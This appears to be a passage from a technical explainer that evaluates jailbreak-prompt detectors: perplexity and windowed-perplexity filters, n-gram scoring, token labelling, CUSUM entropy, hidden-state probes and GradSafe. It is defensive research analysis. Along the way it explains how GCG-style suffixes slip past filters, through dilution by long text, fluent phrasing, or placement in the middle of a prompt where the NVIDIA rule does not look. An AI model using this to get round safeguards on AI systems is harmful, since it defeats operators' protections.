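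Length can also be evidence in the opposite direction. The length rule in NVIDIA's guardrail software divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. This catches long, fluent prompts, including many human-written jailbreaks. A prompt with a perplexity of 1,000 would need a length of almost 90,000 to be flagged, so the rule misses optimised suffixes. A detector that combines length and perplexity is therefore specific to the kind of attack its developers had in mind.

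### The same suffix after a longer text

Perplexity depends on the average surprisal of all tokens in a prompt, so a suffix raises it less when the prompt contains more ordinary text. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens with an average surprisal of 9. If it follows a request of 15 tokens with an average of 3.5, the whole prompt averages (15 × 3.5 + 20 × 9)/35, or 6.64, and its perplexity is about 770. If the same suffix follows 400 tokens with an average of 3, the whole prompt averages 3.29 and its perplexity is about 27. Without the suffix, the longer text would have a perplexity of 20.

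| Ordinary text before the suffix | Perplexity without the suffix | Perplexity with the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens, average surprisal 3.5 | 33 | 767 |
| 50 tokens, average surprisal 3 | 20 | 112 |
| 100 tokens, average surprisal 3 | 20 | 55 |
| 400 tokens, average surprisal 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 1,000 tokens, average surprisal 3 | 20 | 23 |

An attacker can benefit without knowing anything about perplexity, because a request that includes a pasted article or a long set of instructions already has this effect.

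Dilution also explains why longer machine-made attacks have lower perplexities in Alon and Kamfonas's data, where they form a sloping band on a chart with logarithmic scales. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces their measurements and argues that the band results largely from the perplexity formula. The post's author ran GPT-2 on 2,000 samples from three of the same benign datasets, on the same human-written jailbreaks, and on GCG prompts that someone else had published. The perplexities of the human-written jailbreaks matched Alon and Kamfonas's to within about 0.2%, and the new GCG prompts formed the same kind of band.

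The author then tried to produce the band without any real attacks. If the request has little effect on the suffix's probability, the perplexity of the whole prompt depends only on the lengths of the request and suffix, $t_r$ and $t_s$, and their perplexities, $\text{PPL}_r$ and $\text{PPL}_s$.

$$\ln\text{PPL}=\frac{t_r\ln\text{PPL}_r+t_s\ln\text{PPL}_s}{t_r+t_s}$$

The simulation drew requests of about 14.5 tokens with a perplexity near 10 and suffixes of about 28 tokens with a perplexity near 25,000. The simulated prompts overlapped the real ones almost exactly. With the simulation's values, a 35-token prompt has a perplexity of about 5,200 and a 50-token prompt has one of about 800, although the suffix is equally improbable in both.

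The author calls the independence of request and suffix a big assumption, and a good fit does not prove it, because the fit has four adjustable numbers. The fit does show that the slope needs no special explanation, since any improbable string of roughly constant length would produce it when attached to requests of varying length. A classifier that learns where the band lies has partly learned how long GCG suffixes and the requests in one test collection usually are.

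Some of the published GCG prompts in the reproduction were much longer, up to almost 2,000 tokens. Near 1,000 tokens, prompts with a real suffix became hard to distinguish from the same prompts with a row of exclamation marks instead, as the dilution formula predicts.

### Windowed perplexity

The remedy is to average over short stretches instead of the whole prompt. Jain and colleagues divided each prompt into consecutive windows of 10 tokens, computed the perplexity of each window, and flagged the prompt if any window exceeded a threshold. If $W_j$ is the set of tokens in the $j$-th window, the score is

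$$\text{PPL}_{\text{win}}=\max_j\ \exp\left(\frac{1}{|W_j|}\sum_{i\in W_j}s_i\right)$$

A 20-token suffix completely fills at least one window, wherever the window boundaries fall. If the average surprisal in that window is 9, its perplexity is about 8,100, whether 15 or 1,000 ordinary tokens come before the suffix.

The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in the AdvBench requests, as they had used the highest perplexity of any whole request for the plain filter. Each target model had its own threshold because each scored its own input. This procedure needs no examples of attacks, so it cannot fit the threshold to one attack program. But a single odd request in AdvBench can determine the threshold, and its short, harmful instructions may be a poor guide to what ordinary users write.

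They tested both filters on 20-token GCG suffixes optimised jointly against Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. They computed perplexity with these two models and three others from 2023, Falcon-7B-Instruct, ChatGLM-6B and MPT-7B-Chat. The windowed filter caught 100% of the suffix prompts, rounded to the nearest percent, and the plain filter caught almost as many. The AdvBench requests are too short to dilute a suffix's perplexity much, so the test could not show whether windows help on long prompts.

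Later measurements suggest that the exact perplexity threshold hardly matters for unmodified GCG output. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), a study of attacks on groups of cooperating models, reports perplexities of about 5.6 to 320 for AdvBench requests and above 6,000 for most of its GCG prompts, which were generated using Llama 2. A filter with a threshold between 320 and 6,000 would pass all of those requests and catch most of the attacks.

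A 5-token suffix fills at most half of a 10-token window. With the surprisals used above, that window would have an average surprisal of 6 and a perplexity of about 400. If the suffix straddled two windows, both would score lower than that. Shorter windows would dilute the suffix less, but their averages would vary more on ordinary text. Jain and colleagues tried several window lengths against suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, which they had optimised for low perplexity as well as compliance. Windows of 10 tokens worked best on average.

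As with characters per token, checking many windows makes false alarms more likely. Suppose again that surprisals vary independently with a standard deviation of 3, now around an average of 3. A prompt of 400 tokens has 40 windows, and the highest window perplexity would typically be about 150, compared with 20 for the whole prompt. A perplexity of 150 is still far below 8,100, but real text is less even than this model assumes. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the windowed filter flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average.

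NVIDIA's software currently uses a simpler version of the idea. For prompts of more than 20 words, it computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately with a large version of GPT-2, and flags the prompt if either perplexity exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that the rule catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flags 0.04% of prompts that are not jailbreaks.

The first figure follows from how NVIDIA set the threshold. It used the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so one had to fall below it. The false positive rate is more informative because the benign prompts did not determine the threshold. That rate is for English text, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. Because the rule checks only the two ends of a prompt, it should also miss a suffix placed in the middle of a long one.

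All these results concern optimised strings, the kind of input the improbability argument was made for. They do not carry over to attacks in normal prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks, and the filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds.

### Perplexity from word counts

Even a small language model takes time to run. In NVIDIA's own measurements, the check took an average of 115 milliseconds per prompt on a GPU and about 2 seconds on a CPU when it ran on a separate server. A defender can avoid running a neural network by estimating token probabilities from counts.

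This is how language models worked before neural networks. An N-gram model looks at sequences of $N$ tokens and counts how often each occurs in a large collection of text. With $N=2$, the simplest estimate of the probability that token $b$ follows token $a$ is

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{C(ab)}{C(a)}$$

where $C(ab)$ is the number of times the pair occurs and $C(a)$ the number of times $a$ occurs. Suppose that "lentil" occurs 100,000 times in the collection, followed by "soup" 30,000 times and by "lamp" once. The surprisal of "soup" after "lentil" is then 1.2, and that of "lamp" is 11.5. Pairs that never occur need some small probability of their own, or their surprisal would be infinite. The perplexity formula stays the same.

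*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) builds such a model from counts of token pairs in one trillion tokens of text, and computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens. Scoring a prompt only requires looking up its pairs in a table, so it needs no graphics processor. A trillion tokens also represent ordinary text far better than the beginning of a single message, from which ZeroClaw's filter takes its counts.

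Boreiko and colleagues wanted a common standard for comparing attacks. Perplexity from a neural model depends on the model, so researchers using different models may reach different verdicts on the same attack. Counts from a fixed collection of text avoid this problem. They also make each decision easy to check, because an operator can look up which pairs raised the score and how often each occurs in ordinary text. Boreiko and colleagues count ordinary text that the filter accepts as a true positive, so one minus their true positive rate is what other studies call the false positive rate.

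The simpler model uses only the previous token, so it would give a low score to "Give me a recipe for the first time in the end of the day", which makes no sense but consists of common pairs. GPT-2 uses the whole preceding text and can assign a low probability to a word that fits its neighbour but not the sentence. The count model can also give ordinary text a high score. A new product name may form a pair that never occurs in the collection, and the count model, unlike GPT-2, cannot use the name's earlier appearances in the same prompt.

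A filter that keeps only the highest window score discards information about where the improbable tokens are, whether the probabilities come from counts or a neural network. A long part number in an otherwise plain letter can produce one high score, while a suffix of 20 tokens should produce a run of high surprisals that lasts to the end of the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues argue that an isolated spike in windowed perplexity is not enough to identify a suffix, because it does not show that the change persists.

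## The case for following improbability along the prompt

Suppose a 40-token prompt contains 35 tokens with a surprisal of 3 and five with a surprisal of 12. Its perplexity is 62 whether those five tokens are scattered or all come at the end, because perplexity depends on the average surprisal, which ignores order. Some researchers therefore keep surprisal, or a related measure of uncertainty, and replace the average with a method that uses the order of the tokens.

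Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed an early detector of this kind in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*. They reason that an improbable token is more suspicious next to other improbable tokens than among predictable ones, where it probably belongs to normal text. Their detector labels every token as ordinary or adversarial, so it also shows which part of the prompt is suspicious.

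### Labelling tokens in context

The detector compares two explanations of each token. If the token is ordinary, a language model gives its probability in context, and the negative log of that probability is the token's surprisal $s_i$. If the token is adversarial, it came from GCG or a similar search. The true distribution of such tokens is too complicated to write down, so Hu and colleagues assume that the search picks uniformly from $M$ printable tokens. The negative log-probability is then $\ln M$ for every token.

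With $c_i=0$ for an ordinary token and $c_i=1$ for an adversarial one, the detector looks for the labels that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\big[(1-c_i)\,s_i+c_i\ln M\big]+\lambda\sum_{i}|c_{i+1}-c_i|+\mu\sum_i c_i$$

The middle term adds a penalty $\lambda$ each time the label changes from one token to the next. The last term raises or lowers the penalty for labeling any token adversarial. The first token has no context and nearly always has a high surprisal, so Hu and colleagues give it the same penalty under both labels.

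To illustrate the effect of the penalty with invented numbers, let $\ln M$ be 9, $\lambda$ be 5 and $\mu$ be 0. In a prompt with surprisals of 2, 12, 3, 2 and 4 after the first token, labelling the 12 as adversarial would save 3 but add a penalty of 10 for two changes of label, so the detector labels it ordinary. In a prompt with surprisals of 2, 4, 12, 11, 7, 13 and 12, labelling the last five tokens as adversarial saves 10 and adds a penalty of 5 for one change, so the detector flags all five. The token with a surprisal of 7 fits ordinary language better by itself, but giving it a separate label would need two more changes.

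Trying every combination of labels would take too long, since a 40-token prompt has more than a trillion. Dynamic programming avoids this by keeping only two totals at each token: the lowest cost so far if the current token is ordinary, and the lowest cost so far if it is adversarial. Each new total needs only the previous pair. For the second prompt, the totals are:

| Token | Surprisal | Lowest cost if ordinary | Lowest cost if adversarial |
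|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ignored | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| 5 | 11 | 29 | 29 |
| 6 | 7 | 36 | 38 |
| 7 | 13 | 49 | 47 |
| 8 | 12 | 61 | 56 |

At token 4, for example, the adversarial total is 9 plus the smaller of 16 (staying adversarial) and 6 + 5 = 11 (switching from ordinary). The adversarial label has the lower total in the last row, and tracing the lower-total routes backwards from there puts the switch between tokens 3 and 4. The amount of computation grows in proportion to prompt length.

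This method removes the dilution that affects whole-prompt perplexity. Putting 1,000 ordinary tokens before the suffix adds the same amount to the objective for both labellings, so the comparison between them does not change unless the added text makes the suffix easier or harder to predict. The method also needs no fixed window length. If $\lambda$ is zero, the detector classifies each token independently. If $\lambda$ is infinite, all tokens must have the same label and the detector becomes a threshold on whole-prompt perplexity. The default is 20. With the default $\mu$ of −1, an isolated token in the middle of a prompt would then need a surprisal 39 above $\ln M$ to be flagged, which practically never happens.

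The probabilistic version gives each labelling a weight of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ and divides by the sum of all the weights. A similar pass through the prompt gives the probability that each token is adversarial and the probability that none is. In the example, this last probability is 0.6% for the prompt with the run and 99% for the prompt with the single spike. Hu and colleagues report values below $10^{-18}$ for three GCG prompts and above 0.99 for the same requests without a suffix. They call this number a p-value, but it is the probability that the prompt is clean, calculated from assumptions that include the uniform choice of tokens rather than from measured error rates.

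### A perfect score on 107 pairs

Hu and colleagues generated 107 suffixes with GCG and attached them to harmful requests published with that attack. The requests without suffixes served as the negatives. Both versions of the detector classified all 214 prompts correctly using probabilities from the smallest GPT-2 model. They also made no errors with each of seven larger models, up to Llama 2 13B.

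A detector can get perfect results on so few prompts and still have an error rate high enough to matter in practice. If its actual false positive rate were 2.8%, it would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 107 benign prompts. Repeating the test with eight models adds little evidence, because the prompts were the same each time.

The test was also easy. Requests like these differ so much from GCG prompts in perplexity that a plain threshold would probably have separated them perfectly or nearly so, but Hu and colleagues did not compare their detector with one. Their negatives were short English instructions, without code, tables or other languages, and none of the requests was long enough to dilute a suffix. The test therefore included no cases where token order should help.

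Accuracy on individual tokens is more informative because it was not perfect, but the paper gives two sets of figures for the same small GPT-2:

| Settings | Token precision | Token recall | Overlap with the true suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: λ = 20, μ = −1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Tuned: λ = 15.89, μ = 0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The overlap is the number of suffix tokens that the detector flagged, divided by the number of tokens that were either flagged or in the suffix. The two sets of figures differ because they come from different settings. To compare models, Hu and colleagues tried 861 combinations of λ and μ for each model and kept the one with the greatest overlap. The default μ is negative, which favors the adversarial label, so the default settings catch slightly more of the suffix but also flag more of the request. About one flagged token in nine belonged to the request under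 the default settings, compared with fewer than one in a hundred after tuning. Hu and colleagues mention no separate test prompts for the tuned settings, so the default figures are the safer guide to new prompts.

The detector needs token probabilities from any small model and nothing from the target, so a customer of a closed API could use it.

The method's weakness is its assumption that adversarial tokens are nearly random. A token counts as evidence of an attack only if its surprisal is above $\ln M+\mu$. With $M$ = 20,000 printable tokens and the default $\mu$, a token's probability must be below about 1 in 7,400. A fluent suffix whose tokens each have a probability of around 1 in 100 would give no evidence, however long it was. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how attackers generate the text, and they tested only GCG.

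### A running sum of uncertainty

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed their detector for fluent suffixes as well. In place of surprisal it uses next-token entropy,

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\ln p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This is the average surprisal that the model's own prediction implies before the next token appears. An entropy of 2 corresponds to a choice among about 7 equally likely tokens, and an entropy of 3 to a choice among 20. A rare surname has a high surprisal, but the entropy just before it may be ordinary.

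Entropy might reveal fluent attacks because a search program that has to keep its text readable can choose freely only where many tokens are plausible. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high entropy gives the program this freedom. They expect entropy to be higher throughout an optimised suffix, even when none of its tokens is very improbable.

The detector first estimates the normal level of entropy from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. The baseline $\hat\mu_0$ is the median of the entropies in the system prompt. The scale $\hat\sigma_0$ is 1.4826 times their median distance from that baseline, a factor that makes the scale equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data. If the entropies were 1, 1.5, 2, 2.7 and 6, the baseline would be 2 and the scale 1.04. The mean would be 2.64, because the 6 pulls it up.

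The detector then expresses each entropy in the user's message as a distance from the baseline and adds up the distances, never letting the sum fall below zero:

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0},\qquad W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$$

The allowance $k$ is 0 in the main tests. An alarm occurs when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. This procedure is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 to monitor a process continuously.

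With a baseline of 2, a scale of 1 and a threshold of 6, a message containing one isolated spike and then eight tokens at an entropy of 3 gives:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance $Z_t$ | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
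| Running sum $W_t$ | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The spike takes the sum to 4, and three predictable tokens bring it back to zero. The later increases are much smaller, but none is reversed, so the sum reaches 6 at token 11. The detector estimates that the suffix began just after the last zero, at token 6, which is correct here. If the suffix had started immediately after the spike, the alarm would have come after two of its tokens, and the detector would have estimated that it began at the spike.

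The real threshold is much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues give a representative value of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B. A 20-token suffix that starts from a sum of zero has to average 2.2 scale units above the baseline to reach it. On average, GCG suffixes make the sum rise abruptly, while the fluent attacks produce a slower, more variable drift.

A running sum also makes a long benign prompt more likely to cause an alarm. If the prompt's entropies average 0.1 units above the baseline, the sum can be expected to pass 43.9 within about 440 tokens. The sum can also get that high by chance. If the distances were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it would reach 43.9 in fewer than 1% of 200-token prompts but in about a third of 1,000-token prompts. An operator whose users paste in long documents would need a different threshold from one whose users ask short questions.

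### Six models and perplexity-matched prompts

Alshaalan and Rodrigues's benchmark contains 1,012 attacks from five programs: 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST, and 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA. It also contains 1,012 benign prompts, half from TyDiQA (questions in many languages) and half from OpenOrca (varied instructions). To match the two classes, the researchers sorted the perplexities of three fluent attacks into 70 bins and drew benign prompts in the same proportions.

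They compared the running sum with windowed perplexity, using windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens. They chose each threshold to maximize F1 on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. The table gives the best window for each model.

| Model | Best window | F1, window | F1, running sum | AUROC, window | AUROC, running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 15 tokens | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
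| LLaMA-2-13B | 10 tokens | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10 tokens | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 token | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 tokens | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The running sum is clearly ahead on the two LLaMA models, which date from 2023. On the other four, its lead in F1 is smaller than the standard deviation (0.08 to 0.11) of its own score across the five test portions. Both detectors were tested on the same portions, so this spread doesn't directly test the difference between them, but it shows how much the result depends on which prompts are tested. The running sum also doesn't require an operator to choose a window length, an advantage the scores don't reflect. The best length varies from 1 to 15 tokens, and an operator would not know it beforehand.

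The gap between the running sum and the best window widened when Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose benign prompts with higher perplexities than the attacks. After they tripled the target perplexities and retuned the thresholds, the average F1 over the six models was 0.82 for the running sum and 0.74 for the best window. Multilingual or technical prompts may have similarly high perplexities, so the result favours the running sum for operators with such users.

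They also tested whether the improvement came from entropy or from the summing. On LLaMA-2-7B, they applied each method to each signal:

| Method | F1 with surprisal | F1 with entropy | AUROC with surprisal | AUROC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.706 |

Using a running sum instead of an average adds 12 to 14 points of F1 for both surprisal and entropy. Surprisal does better than entropy with either method, and leads by nearly 6 points with the running sum. The experiment thus supports the claim that averaging was at fault, but it weakens the case for switching to entropy. Surprisal in the attacks must still be raised over long stretches, even though the perplexity of the whole prompt looks normal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep entropy for the rest of their work because, they say, only entropy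 allows a baseline grounded in the system prompt. That reason is not obviously decisive, because the same forward pass also supplies surprisals for the system prompt. It would be useful to compare the two signals on the other five models.

Setting the allowance $k$ to 0.5, which subtracts half a unit at every token, lowers the F1 on every model, to between 0.70 and 0.85. Setting it to −0.5, which adds half a unit at every token, raises the F1 to between 0.81 and 0.86. But with a negative $k$ the sum grows even on text exactly at the baseline, so the score partly measures length. The researchers matched benign prompts to attacks by perplexity but not by length, and they did not test a detector that uses length alone, so some of the separation may come from attacks being longer than the benign prompts.

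The detector needs token probabilities, which some closed APIs withhold, and some benign prompts for setting the threshold. The summing takes almost no computation, which is why Alshaalan and Rodrigues also propose the detector as a gate in front of a guard classifier. The detector may not have to run on the target model, however. All six models scored the same attack prompts, so many of the suffixes were presumably optimised against some other model. A customer of a closed API could perhaps use an open model instead, though Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not test this directly.

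### The false positive rate behind an F1 of 0.82

For the main benchmark, Alshaalan and Rodrigues report no false positive rate at the tuned threshold. The figure of about 22% for LLaMA-2-7B follows from the F1 and the precision $P$, which is 79.55%. Together they give the recall:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{F_1\,P}{2P-F_1}=\frac{0.818\times0.7955}{2\times0.7955-0.818}\approx0.84$$

The two classes are the same size, so the false positive rate is the recall multiplied by the ratio of benign to adversarial prompts among those flagged, which is 0.84 × 0.2045/0.7955, or about 22%. For the best window, which has an F1 of 0.737 and a precision of 66.32%, the same calculation gives a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 42%. These are estimates, because the F1 is an average over five thresholds and the precision comes from only one.

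An appendix contains measured rates for a smaller, separately built set with 724 attacks from three programs and nearly 800 benign prompts. There the benign perplexities match those of the fluent attacks or are shifted to two or three times as high:

| Benign perplexity relative to attacks | False positive rate, running sum | True positive rate, running sum | False positive rate, 15-token window | True positive rate, 15-token window |
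|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 29% | 84% | 37% | 82% |
| Double | 20% | 83% | 49% | 80% |
| Triple | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |

The 22% estimate is within the measured range of 18% to 29%. The researchers left Swahili and Finnish out of this set to avoid extreme tokenization effects, so the rates do not cover the languages they expected to be hardest. In the last row, the window's best F1 comes from flagging almost everything, as happened with whole-prompt perplexity on the main benchmark.

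The running sum raises roughly half as many false alarms as the best window at about the same recall, but it still flags around one benign prompt in five. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, it would raise about 260 false alarms for every attack it caught. The benign prompts are harder than typical traffic by design, so an operator might see a lower false-alarm rate. The results can therefore be used to rank the two detectors on difficult inputs, but not to predict how many ordinary users either would block.

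The running sum also locates suffixes well. On LLaMA-2-7B, none of its alarms on attacks came before the suffix began, while windowed perplexity often flagged a window containing both the end of the request and the start of the suffix. Part of this difference arises because the running sum raises its alarm at a single token, which can't straddle the boundary as a window can. The running sum also tends to raise alarms late, after evidence has accumulated, which makes an alarm before the suffix less likely.

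### Attack programs missing from the tuning data

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested how well a threshold transfers to a new attack. They left out one attack program, tuned the threshold on the remaining programs and the benign prompts, and tested it on the omitted program and the benign prompts. They repeated this for each program and model, with pools of three, four and five programs.

| Programs in the pool | F1, running sum (k = 0) | F1, best window |
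|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The running sum loses its advantage here. The comparison somewhat favors windowed perplexity, because the researchers picked the best window for each model and missing program after seeing the results. The running sum leads by 0.02 or 0.03 when $k$ is −0.5.

Class sizes can explain most of the fall in F1 from about 0.8 to below 0.5. Each test contains 100 to 312 attacks and all 1,012 benign prompts, so the same false positive rate lowers precision much more than in the balanced test. With a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 22%, F1 would be 0.41 for the 100 BEAST prompts, 0.57 for a program with 200 prompts and 0.66 for AdvPrompter, with an average of 0.56 over the five programs. The remaining 0.09 of the fall probably reflects thresholds that suit the new attack less well. AUROC, which does not depend on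 the class sizes or the threshold, stays near 0.9 for both detectors. They still rank unfamiliar attacks above most benign prompts, but an operator who has seen no examples of an attack may set the threshold in the wrong place.

Each of these attacks is a request followed by a suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave two other cases to future work: adversarial text at the start of a prompt and instructions hidden in retrieved documents. A role-play jailbreak written in a single voice has no boundary where uncertainty would have to shift.

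### Entropy inside the network

A defender with access to the target model's activations can follow uncertainty through the layers of the network as well as along the prompt. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

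In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) computed entropy this way at eight layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. They compared static features of the resulting series, such as its mean, maximum and standard deviation, with trend features. One trend feature, monotonicity, is the share of steps that move in a chosen direction. In the series 5, 4, 4.5, 3, 2, three of the four steps go down, so the downward monotonicity is 0.75. Another, Kendall's tau, compares the values at every pair of positions. In the same series, one of the ten pairs goes up and nine go down, so tau is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.

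At a layer about 69% of the way through the network, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma across six pairings of a harmful with a benign dataset. Kendall's tau varied less between models, at 0.80 on Llama and Gemma and 0.75 on Qwen. Entropy tended to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma, so a defender has to determine the direction for each model from examples.

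Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in the trend and that static features carry little of it. On one pairing of datasets, mean entropy supports this for Llama and Gemma, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.62, but it reached 0.89 on Qwen. Their full per-layer results support the conclusion less well. On Qwen, the standard deviation of entropy scores 0.939 at the same layer, almost the same as monotonicity. On Gemma, the maximum scores 0.84 at that layer and beats all three of the main trend features. On Llama, the mean reaches 0.91 at the last layer. No value in these tables is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers chose the direction of each feature after seeing the data, so the figures may be too high. Even so, at least one static feature did well on every model, though which one varied.

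The data also limit what the study can show about jailbreaks. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which are collections of harmful requests. The researchers did not check whether any prompt made a model comply. The benign prompts in the main test come from general chat and the harmless part of a jailbreak dataset. The two classes differ in topic, phrasing and probably length. Nikolenko and colleagues list comparisons with perplexity, length and topic as future work, and describe their results as a diagnosis of the signal rather than a finished detector.

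In a harder test, the researchers replaced the benign prompts with those of JailbreakBench, which concern sensitive topics without being harmful, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the two classes, but complete overlap would give 0.5. On Llama, the AUROC against StrongREJECT was 0.09, so the benign prompt scored as more harmful in 91% of pairs. A reversal this strong suggests that monotonicity tracks some feature of form, such as length or the phrasing of a one-sentence command, that is more pronounced in the JailbreakBench prompts than in the StrongREJECT ones.

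*Before the Last Token* (2026) tracks hidden states along the prompt and uses labelled examples to learn what a harmful sequence looks like. It starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state at the prompt's final token. The probe misses some jailbreaks because evidence of harm appears at earlier tokens but has disappeared by the last one. Taking the highest probe score at any position proved too noisy, so the study fits one hidden Markov model to harmful requests and another to benign ones. Like the probabilistic detector of Hu and colleagues, each model assumes that the text moves between two unobserved states. The score is the difference between the log probabilities that the two models give to the prompt's hidden states, divided by the prompt's length.

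This method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the probe had missed on a Llama model, 106 of 118 on a Mistral model and 310 of 328 on OLMo3. The researchers set the threshold using ordinary harmful and benign prompts, without any examples of jailbreaks. These figures cover only the jailbreaks that the probe missed and do not measure false alarms. Both this method and the one in the entropy study need the model's hidden states but not gradients.

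## The case for looking past the surface: gradients, model behaviour and classifiers

A pasted serial number and an optimised suffix may have the same perplexity, but only the suffix makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A plainly worded harmful request may be as fluent as a harmless one. Some researchers conclude that a detector should examine what a prompt asks for or what it does to the model, not the prompt's form. Their detectors use the target model's gradients, its replies, or a second model trained on labelled examples.

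### GradSafe: the changes that compliance would require

A model with safety training seldom begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". Making that opening likely would mean undoing part of the training. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) expected this to change the same parameters in the same direction for any harmful request, and expected the changes for harmless requests to look different.

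Their detector calculates these changes but never makes them. It pairs the prompt $x$ with the reply "Sure" and computes the loss

$$L(x)=-\ln p_\theta(\text{Sure}\mid x)$$

which is the surprisal of "Sure" after that prompt. The gradient of $L$ shows how a small change in each parameter $\theta$ would alter this surprisal. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient contains 7 billion numbers, and most of them say little about safety.

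Xie and colleagues used four reference prompts to choose which parts of the gradient to keep. Two were unsafe (a request for fake news and a role-play request for pornography) and two were safe (how to make a cake, and a story about pets). They split the gradient of every weight matrix into its rows and columns, which gave about 2.5 million slices for Llama-2 7B. For each slice, they averaged the two unsafe gradients to get a reference direction. They compared all four prompts' gradients with this reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They kept a slice if the unsafe prompts' average similarity exceeded the safe prompts' average by more than 1.

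Suppose a slice has three parameters, the unsafe gradients are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and the safe gradients are (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1). The reference is the average of the unsafe gradients, (1.5, 1.5, 0). Each unsafe gradient has a similarity of 0.95 to it, and each safe gradient has a similarity of −0.5. The gap is 1.45, so the slice stays. No similarity can exceed 1, so a gap above 1 requires the safe gradients to point, on average, away from the reference. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns had a gap above 1, or some 200,000 slices.

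To score a new prompt, the detector computes its gradient and averages the similarities over the set $K$ of kept slices:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_k}L(x),\,r_k\big)$$

Here $r_k$ is the stored reference for slice $k$. The detector flags prompts that score above 0.25. If labelled examples are available, a variant learns a weight for each slice instead of taking the plain average.

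Two experiments support the explanation. In the first, Xie and colleagues replaced "Sure" with other replies. The detector worked almost as well with "I'm sorry", which also concerns the choice between complying and refusing, but much worse with the neutral reply "I". In the second, they ran the detector on the version of Llama-2 that had no safety training. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.94 to 0.57, on a test where random scores would get about 0.44. The detector thus depends on what the model learned in safety training, and would probably be poor at detecting kinds of harm that the training did not cover.

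GradSafe can flag a harmful request in ordinary English because it uses information that no text statistic measures. It needs a backward pass through the model for every prompt, which typically takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Storing all the gradients at once also takes as much memory as the weights. However, GradSafe generates no text, so the computation it needs does not grow with the length of the answer. The operator needs the model's weights, so Xie and colleagues could not test GPT-4. A customer of a closed API could run GradSafe on an open model instead, but would then detect what the open model has learned to refuse.

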